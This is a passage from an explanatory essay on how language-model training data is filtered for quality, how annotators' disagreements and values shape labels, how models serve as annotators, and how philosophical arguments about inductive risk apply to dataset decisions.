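The second was 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tended to prompt personal stories, scored much lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

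The third was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower even than a collection of self-published novels.

The results show that "high quality" was a misleading name for the filter's score, though OpenAI did not design the filter to check facts or judge poetry, and Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that examiners and prize juries have biases of their own. The researchers conclude that no collection of text is truly general-purpose, because the right selection depends on what the model is for. This is the same idea as fitness for use, and it poses a problem for developers who want one model to do everything.

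### Rating pages for educational value

Developers now often ask a language model to rate web pages. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb. They prompted Llama 3, a model from Meta, to judge how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page can earn up to five points, the first for containing some basic information on an educational topic and the third for being coherent and introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". To earn all five, it must contain nothing too complex for a schoolchild.

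The low level was deliberate. Penedo and colleagues wanted to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers.

Rating 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a large model would have cost too much, so the team had Llama rate 460,000 pages and trained a much smaller model to predict its ratings. They then tested the small model on 50,000 of these pages. The test treated Llama's ratings as correct and did not check them. The small model got an F1 score of 82%, a measure that counts both the good pages it missed and the bad pages it let through.

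The team kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of FineWeb. They chose this cut-off because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and reasoning and results on other tests, such as sentence completion. Topics like education and history became more common in the remaining text, while entertainment, business and travel became rarer.

Developers still use both FineWeb-Edu and the idea behind it. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists the dataset among that model's training data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, whose developers trained their own scorer on pages that people had rated for use in primary and grade school. They tightened the filter during training, keeping the top 50% of pages in one phase and the top 35% in a later one.

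### Learning from favourite examples

Other developers still use OpenAI's method but with different examples. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a competition, DCLM, in which everyone uses the same training recipe and only the data differ. They tried several sets of favoured examples, keeping the top 10% of pages each time. The main score, Core, is average accuracy on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%.

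| Examples of good text | Core | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mixture like GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes is a collection of artificial instructions and answers for training chatbots. Explain Like I'm Five is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to hard questions. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the examples from OpenHermes and the forum's highly rated posts are mostly questions and answers rather than the prose of encyclopedias or books.

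The definition of good writing changed because the new examples produced better test scores. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier built this way gave many well-written, informative pages a 0% chance of being high quality. It may have learned to treat the style of news articles as a sign of low quality. If so, the same article about an election could score very well under GPT-3's filter and very badly under DCLM's.

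When Li and colleagues compared quality filters with human ratings of documents, how closely a filter agreed with the ratings did not predict how good a model it would produce. *MiniCPM4* (2025) goes further and chooses examples for its classifier from text that improves a model in training, on the assumption that such text will also make good examples.

### Other languages

Rating prompts have spread well beyond English, often with the original scale. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reused FineWeb-Edu's scale to compare Romanian with English. It labelled 50 Romanian texts by hand, added 50 translated from FineWeb-Edu with their existing scores, and used all 100 to choose which model and prompt would rate the rest. This is a small sample for a decision that affects a whole language's training data, and half of its scores came from the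 English filter.

Different rating models also use the scale differently. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes JQL, a method for filtering text in many languages. Raters based on Google's Gemma gave higher scores on average than raters based on Mistral's model, which in turn gave higher scores than raters based on Llama. A cut-off of 3 would therefore keep different amounts of text depending on the rater, so JQL keeps a percentage of pages instead. Across 13 languages, this gave better results than FineWeb2, the rule-based multilingual successor to FineWeb. The raters largely agreed on the order of the pages, with a rank correlation above 0.87, but models that learned from similar text could also share the same mistakes.

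A filter that works in English may not help in other languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), a classifier based on DCLM's examples improved results in French, while one based on FineWeb-Edu's ratings gave no improvement over unfiltered data. Developers can also ask fluent speakers to set the filter thresholds for their own language.

### What the better scores measure

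The case for filtering is strong. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, a larger gain than it looks because guessing gets 25%. On ARC, which tests school science, the score rose from 46% to 57%. Li and colleagues also checked whether DCLM's filter had simply let in pages that contained the test questions. When they removed the overlaps with MMLU and trained again, the MMLU score did not fall.

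Text that quality filters reject seems to be worse for training. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose developers trained one version only on rejected text. That version did worst on German tasks.

Some text is useless to everyone. Julia Kreutzer, Isaac Caswell and colleagues asked 51 volunteers, who between them spoke 70 languages, to check samples from five public multilingual datasets. The volunteers covered 205 of the single-language collections in these datasets and found that at least 15 had no usable text. Whether a page is garbled or labelled with the wrong language is not a matter of taste. Filtering can also weaken unpleasant associations. In FineWeb, the word "Jewish" often occurred near "singles" and "dating", and such links to dating were weaker in FineWeb-Edu.

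The doubts are about what "better" means. A filter that selects material for teaching schoolchildren produced its largest gain on school science questions, a real gain but also the one it was most likely to produce. Penedo and colleagues also measured the two models' perplexity on other kinds of writing. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| Type of text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
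| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Research papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filtered data were better for mathematics and much worse for tweets. Most of the damage affected both dialects, so it seems to come from removing informal writing in general. But filtering also widened the gap between them. Perplexity on the African American tweets went from 2.5 to 3.0 times that on the White-aligned ones. Someone building a maths tutor could reasonably accept this, but someone building a tool to moderate social media should not. MMLU scores do not capture the damage or the wider gap. Li and colleagues say DCLM should expand to cover fairness, safety and languages other than English.

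### Removing the bad or finding the good

When filtering improves test scores, it isn't because the filter finds pages resembling the favoured examples, which is the reason developers usually give. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues tested this explanation with several sets of examples in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). As they filtered more strictly, models usually got better at ARC's easier questions. But beyond a certain point, the models usually got worse at predicting the favoured examples, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

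The explanation lies in how the classifier calculates its score. Ideally,

score = p(favoured) / (p(favoured) + p(crawl))

where the two terms are how common that kind of document is among the favoured examples and in the crawl. Suppose one kind of document has a value of 4 in both. Its score is 4/8, or 0.5. Another kind has a value of 1 among the favoured examples and only 0.1 in the crawl, which gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The second kind wins although it is much less typical of the favoured examples, because it is so unlike the crawl. A strict filter therefore selects text that resembles only part of the favoured set.

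The text that these filters favour happens to suit the tests. In one experiment, researchers used a filter to build a favoured set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then used this set as the examples for a second, stricter filter, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%. Of the example sets they tried, ARC's easier questions led to the best results on those same questions.

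Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether one dataset is cleaner than another. Training on the cleaner text should make a model better even at predicting the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made dirty text by scrambling the words in some documents. It did not hold for the levels of quality that a classifier assigned, and they think those levels are closer to differences in style or subject. They still recommend filters, but for removing bad text at scale rather than for picking a small set of the best text.

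Style affects the scores that quality filters give. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters reacted more strongly. About 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

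Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students on a master's course to rate 100 pages with the same prompt, and the students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. A clearer page may be more educational, and the prompt gives credit for clear writing, but the students' scores suggest that Llama gave too much. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. They also worry that someone could use such rewriting to get propaganda into training data.

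### Whether filters will last

The value of a filter also depends on how much computing power a developer has. Mohri and colleagues compared their unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. All but one of the filters clearly helped small models, and the smallest model never seemed likely to do better without filtering. But models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions, if they trained for long enough.

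The better results from unfiltered text are surprising because nearly three-quarters of the unfiltered sample failed the filter for English, and the researchers measured success by how well the models predicted three English datasets, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are themselves filtered. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together on a scrambled page.

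The comparison favours large datasets because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read repeatedly. Some developers instead have more good text than they have the computing power to train on. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would beat filtering it with a standard set of rules only with about 10^30 computing operations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast for 2030. For now, filtering mainly helps developers make good use of limited computing power. This is a good reason to filter, but the rejected text may still be worth learning from.

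The same may be true of some toxic text. Mohri and colleagues cite Kenneth Li and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a model that has seen toxic text in pretraining represents toxicity better, so developers can remove toxic behaviour more easily later. If this is right, a blocklist like C4's could make a model harder to correct, as well as removing the medical and legal pages from its training data.

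Mohri and colleagues expect the most serious damage to come from text that is false but otherwise looks like good text. A model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. They searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and world religions, and found that pages supporting the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it. Those subjects probably attract less misinformation than vaccines or elections do. A filter that scores style would be little help against convincing falsehoods, since GPT-3's filter gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores.

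## Whose labels and preferences count as correct

Developers can check a quality filter by training a model on the text it keeps. Some labels are easier to check, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. But developers also pay annotators to decide whether a comment is offensive, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or which of two answers is better, and careful people disagree about such things.

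### Matching an expert's labels

ETSI measures label quality as the share of labels that match an expert-validated gold standard:

label quality = N(correct) / N(total) × 100%

In one example, an auditor checks ten labels in a dataset for self-driving cars. Each label is a box around an object and the object's name. A label counts as correct if the name matches the expert's and the box overlaps the expert's box by at least 90%. Seven labels pass, so label quality is 70%.

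Two of the three failures have the wrong name, such as "truck" for a car. The third is a pedestrian with the right name and an overlap of 88%, so with a minimum of 85% the same labels would have scored 80%. The formula also doesn't account for the expert's mistakes, so an annotator who is right when the expert is wrong loses a point.

### Agreement between annotators

Experts are expensive, so developers often have two or more annotators label the same items and check how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because people who nearly always choose the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

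κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two moderators read the same 100 comments. Each calls 90 of them "fine" and 10 "offensive", and they agree on 80. If they had picked labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "fine" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "offensive" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 82%. Then

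κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

The low score is justified here. With these numbers, all 80 agreements must be on "fine", so the moderators never agreed that a comment was offensive. If each had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Barrett and Sherman (2019), in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*, call kappa's odd behaviour with skewed labels the "paradox problem". They prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement and can handle missing labels and more than two annotators. Skewed labels still affect alpha, though, and the moderators' alpha is also about −0.11.

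Barrett (Bloomberg) and Sherman (Google) used alpha to measure agreement in a project that rated how closely pairs of legal sentences matched in meaning. They revised the instructions over five rounds, until two experienced lawyers reached an alpha of 0.889. (A common scale counts anything above 0.8 as almost perfect.) Five less experienced legal workers then rated 35,136 pairs over three months. To save money, only one person rated each pair, but twice a week several of the workers rated the same small set, and the lawyers reviewed their disagreements and told them how to improve.

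Alpha was above 0.8 for most of the 21 shared sets, and it varied less from set to set as the project went on. Barrett and Sherman take this as a sign that the labels were getting better, which a single early measurement would not have shown. There was no comparison group, so practice alone might explain the change. High agreement also doesn't prove that labels are correct, since five people who had all learned the same mistake would have a perfect alpha. But the method suits this task, because lawyers should know better than most people whether two legal sentences mean the same thing.

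### A vote on one comment

It is less clear who the experts on offensiveness would be. Agreement scores for such judgements are usually much lower. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Such low scores could result from careless annotation or from differences in annotators' values.

Suppose 100 annotators read a comment. Seventy come from group A, where 20% find it offensive, and 30 come from group B, where 90% do. That gives 14 + 27 = 41 votes for "offensive", so the majority label is "not offensive". If each group supplied half the annotators, 55% would vote "offensive" and the label would change, although nobody had changed their mind or made a mistake. The label becomes "offensive" once group B makes up more than about 43% of the annotators. As with surveys, equal and proportional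 shares serve different purposes.

Routine quality checks can then make the panel more lopsided. If "not offensive" becomes the gold standard, group A scores 80% on this comment and group B scores 10%. If the same pattern held across many comments, a firm that dropped its lowest-scoring annotators would mostly drop people from group B. The data would then look better because the remaining annotators would agree more often.

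Few projects use close to 100 annotators. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, put the usual number at three to five. Three people drawn at random from this pool would label the comment "offensive" about 37% of the time, so the label would depend a good deal on which three were drawn.

### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for real differences of this kind in two studies of Americans. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then answered questions about their own attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing.

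Annotators' attitudes mattered a lot for the anti-Black posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Ratings of racism also had a correlation of 0.53 with believing that hate speech does harm and −0.44 with being conservative. The annotator's own race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators rated them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

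Part of the first result is close to true by definition, because the scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies this will probably see less racism in a post. But this doesn't help a developer decide whether to use that person's labels.

The results for posts in African American English were weaker. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find these posts more offensive, but white annotators did not. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist was only 0.09. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators for each post. Conservatives in this study did rate the African American English posts as more offensive and more racist, though some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs.

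A firm that balances its annotators by race could still have a panel with unbalanced attitudes. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators report both annotators' race and their attitudes.

Perspective is a widely used commercial system that scores how toxic a text is. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the result only hints that Perspective had learned to rate posts more like the first group.

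### Experts and the public on chatbot safety

Aroyo and colleagues, mostly at Google, built the DICES dataset to study disagreement about whether chatbots' replies are safe. Its conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

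A rater's verdict on each of the 350 conversations was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation. The company's safety experts also gave each conversation a gold label, which differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of cases. Only the gold label was "unsafe" in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority verdict was in 4%.

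ETSI's formula gives the majority's labels a quality score of 66%. The experts' labels would get the same score if the majority were the gold standard, so the formula can't show which side was wrong. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are probably the better guide to company policy. The raters' labels may better reflect what users would find unsafe, at least if the raters resemble the users.

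### Which answer people prefer

Preference rankings have a more direct effect on how chatbots answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, saw up to four models' replies to their first message, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects because the researchers had asked for them.

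In an earlier questionnaire, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model should share their values, with scores that averaged 54 and varied widely.

The models' ranking depended on who voted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, and a small model from Mistral was seven places higher among people born in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 participants.

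Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's decision by drawing a small group of participants, letting the group pick its favourite model, and measuring how much everyone else liked that model. Small groups often picked badly. In the American sample, models picked by 100 white participants suited the population as a whole at least as well as models picked by 100 representative participants, but they left non-white participants worse off, which an average over everyone would not have shown.

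Even the best model for the American sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models. PRISM is still a sample of English-speaking online workers, and it leans white, Western and educated.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that annotators are also limited to choosing from the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If annotators see only secular replies, the dataset can't record that anyone wanted a religious one.

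Researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose between replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose English replies were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of participants' preferences reflected those values. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, often none was traditional.

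Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. Someone still had to decide which values to look for, and the survey tested only a few broad ones.

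### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to store every label instead of only the winning one. DICES does this and also records each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. Later users can then recount the votes under another rule, which is impossible if the developer kept only the final label, such as "not offensive". *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to demonstrate a standard field for annotators' demographics.

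A second method is to train a model to predict what each annotator would say. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that majority votes lose each annotator's consistency as well as the minority's view. Each annotator may be consistent, but the majority can call one sentence hate speech and a very similar one acceptable because different people decided each vote. A model trained on the majority labels can't distinguish this inconsistency from noise. *Beyond Majority Voting* takes a middle course and groups annotators by how often they agree, so it doesn't have to assume that people of the same race or age think alike.

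*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adds a step in which the developer explicitly decides whose predictions count. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The software picks annotators who fit, predicts how each would label a new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

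The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. In the example of groups A and B, an average of 49% of a twelve-member jury would favour "offensive" if group B had five seats, and 55% if it had six. A developer who learns that the label depends on a single seat might reasonably send the comment to a human moderator.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the annotators of a large existing dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicts each juror's rating, with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. These results show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the changed decisions were better. The jurors never see the comment or discuss it with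 each other, and the developer decides who is on the jury.

### The case for one answer

Developers still have good reasons to reduce all this to one label. One is that some annotators are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who had rated the 350 conversations, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Treating every rating as a sincere opinion would have kept a lot of noise in the data.

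Of the 61 men, 14 were removed, compared with only 5 of the 62 women. More of the men may simply have been careless, but the removals changed a panel that the researchers had worked to balance. They concede that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error or a badly designed task. Speed seems a fairer test than disagreement with the majority, because it doesn't depend on which answer someone gave.

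Some labels also require expertise. A representative sample of the public should not decide what a legal sentence means or whether a chatbot's medical claim is correct. But a single conversation can raise both technical questions and questions about what is acceptable. An expert who knows that a claim about vaccines is false has no similar authority on whether a joke about a religion goes too far.

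A company can also reduce disagreement by asking a narrower question. Sap and colleagues asked for people's own perceptions, but they acknowledge that annotators for many hate speech datasets worked from detailed definitions, which may produce more uniform labels. "Does this comment break rule 4?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this offensive?", and it is the right question for a platform that wants to enforce its rules. But whoever wrote rule 4 made the value judgement, and high agreement between annotators shows only that the rule is clear.

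A platform must either leave a comment up or do something about it, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can make every user happy. Majority voting is a sensible way to correct random mistakes, and any other rule would also leave some people outvoted. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, is therefore too sweeping when it calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The better objection is to discarding the votes afterwards, because nobody can then find out who was outvoted.

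### Models as annotators

Collecting labels and preferences from thousands of people is slow and expensive, and Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. Developers therefore increasingly use language models instead, as they do to rate web text. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which values the 21 models' replies expressed, after checking that it matched their own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value.

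That check makes sense when the researchers know what they are looking for. On a question such as offensiveness, a model can match the majority's labels well and still be a poor substitute for many annotators. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore looked at whose labels models reproduce.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 openly available models on rating how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are, and how intimate tweets are. They had 43,402 ratings from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of the scale with the ratings from each demographic group, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

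When not told whose view to take, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047, which is comparable to shifting nearly a fifth of a model's answers by one point on the five-point scale. The models matched men and women about equally well.

Telling instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a particular group is an obvious remedy, but it backfired for the groups that most needed it. Asking for a Black annotator's view made the answers less like those of Black annotators, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators found the comments somewhat more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models' ratings overshot the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet asking for a woman's view also raised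 the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of the group.

The same prompts helped every group when used with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that instruction training is a source of the problem. Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at adopting a group's view. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better. Each text also had only about six human ratings, so a group's view of any one text may come from just one or two people.

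More detailed profiles don't seem to help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of up to nine attributes, such as age, religion and politics, with five smaller models on five tasks. Agreement with human annotators was usually highest with zero to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. On toxicity, the best combination raised one model's kappa from 0.28 to 0.32, which is still low. On politeness, adding race lowered another model's kappa from 0.35 to 0.25.

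The comparison somewhat favours short profiles, because eight attributes give 28 possible pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 will tend to look good partly by luck. But luck can't explain why so many profiles did worse than no profile at all.

Other studies also find gaps between models and human annotators, though not always the same ones. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with content moderation labels from several countries. On three of its four datasets, the models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied by model. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) had a model label abusive messages while posing as a series of invented people. Six of these personas matched no human annotator in the dataset, and systems trained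 on the model's labels did worse when tested on human labels.

Group averages can also be misleading. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alipour and colleagues, which found that how hard a text is to judge and how sensitive the individual annotator is explain judgements better than demographics do. They also cite earlier work showing that individuals often differ more than groups do. A model that perfectly reproduced the average judgements of Black annotators would still be wrong about many of them. Occhipinti and colleagues advise developers to recruit people from a group if they want that group's judgements.

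## Whether data quality can be judged without values

A developer who decides whose labels to use for offensive jokes is making a value judgement, and few people would deny it. It is less obvious whether values also enter judgements that look technical, such as whether a page is spam or a measurement is sound. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with examples from medicine and manufacturing, and their arguments apply to datasets with little change.

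### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that values enter into science. ("Qua" means "as".) Rudner first set aside some weaker arguments, such as that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices. Opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that prejudice is a fault scientists should reduce.

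Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists can learn from more testing how likely a mistake is, but not how much worse a death is than a broken buckle.

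Statistical conventions can hide this decision. A researcher who uses the common 5% significance level accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to show one. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk" (Douglas, 2000, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*). He thought that values could never count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, but that setting a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses required deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

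### One classifier, two datasets

Developers face the same decision when they filter out harmful web pages. Suppose a classifier gives each page a probability p of being harmful. Removing a page is a mistake if the page is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × (cost of wrongful removal). Keeping it is a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is p × (cost of wrongful retention). Removal is the cheaper choice when

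p > (cost of wrongful removal) / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of wrongful retention)

The cut-off, meaning the probability of harm above which a company removes a page, depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A company that makes a chatbot for children might think keeping a harmful page is four times as bad as losing a harmless one. If it gives wrongful removal a weight of 1 and wrongful retention a weight of 4, its cut-off is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. A company that makes a research tool for doctors might worry more about losing frank pages on sex or drugs. If it gives wrongful removal a weight of 4 and wrongful retention a weight of 1, its cut-off is 0.8.

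Suppose there are 1,000 pages. The classifier gives 700 of them a probability of 0.05, 200 a probability of 0.4, and 100 a probability of 0.9, and these probabilities are accurate. The table shows the effect of each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Pages removed | Harmless pages lost | Harmful pages kept | Cost by the children's company's values | Cost by the medical company's values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
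| 0.2 | 300 | 130 | 35 | 270 | 555 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 115 | 470 | 155 |

The companies agree about every page's probability, but one trains on 700 pages and the other on 900. Each would be making a mistake by its own values if it used the other's dataset. A better classifier would reduce the conflict. If it correctly gave every page a probability of 0 or 1, both companies would keep the same pages.

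The formula simplifies real filtering because it assumes that each kind of error is equally bad for every page. Losing a page about cancer symptoms is probably worse than losing an advert, though C4's blocklist treated them alike. Developers also rarely write down how bad they consider each kind of error. FineWeb-Edu's team avoided having to do this by comparing test results, but it still had to decide how much worse it would let some results get to improve others.

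### The same slides, three results

A cut-off comes late in the process, when someone already has a score and must act on it. Douglas argues that inductive risk also arises earlier, when researchers choose a method, record their data and interpret them. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats various doses for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for the female rats, which numbered about 50 at each dose.

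Pathologists have assessed those rats' liver slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour count changed each time, although nobody had repeated the experiment. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a newer classification meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote. They counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. The state of Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

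A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer, which may leave the public with too little protection, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas generally supports hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists as a safeguard, but it could not work fully here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in the high-dose rats.

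A label in a training set can hide a value judgement. If a company tells its annotators to mark a chatbot's reply as unsafe whenever they are in doubt, it has decided that missing an unsafe reply is worse than flagging a safe one. A buyer who receives only the labels can't tell how many of the replies marked unsafe were doubtful cases.

Douglas limits the role of values in science. Where there is almost no chance of error, its consequences hardly matter. Some research, such as that on the properties of atom beams, may have no foreseeable effect on anyone outside the field. Wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. Researchers can also reduce both kinds of error by collecting more data, though a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

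### Leaving the decision to the user

A pathologist could avoid the choice by giving each growth a probability of being cancerous. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed something like this for science in general. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

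Suppose a test shows that a batch of polio vaccine very probably, but not certainly, contains no live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If a scientist just declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough. If the scientist reports the probability instead, both can make the right decision.

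This is good advice for people who make datasets. A developer who published all 1,000 pages with their probabilities would serve both the children's company and the medical company. DICES does much the same for labels by including every rater's answers.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was one of the strongest against his view.

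A classifier's probabilities come from labelled examples, so someone had to decide what "harmful" meant and what to do with doubtful pages. A developer can partly avoid these judgements by making a narrower claim, such as "there is a 40% chance that most of these 100 annotators would call this page harmful". Anyone could check that claim by asking the annotators, but someone still has to choose them.

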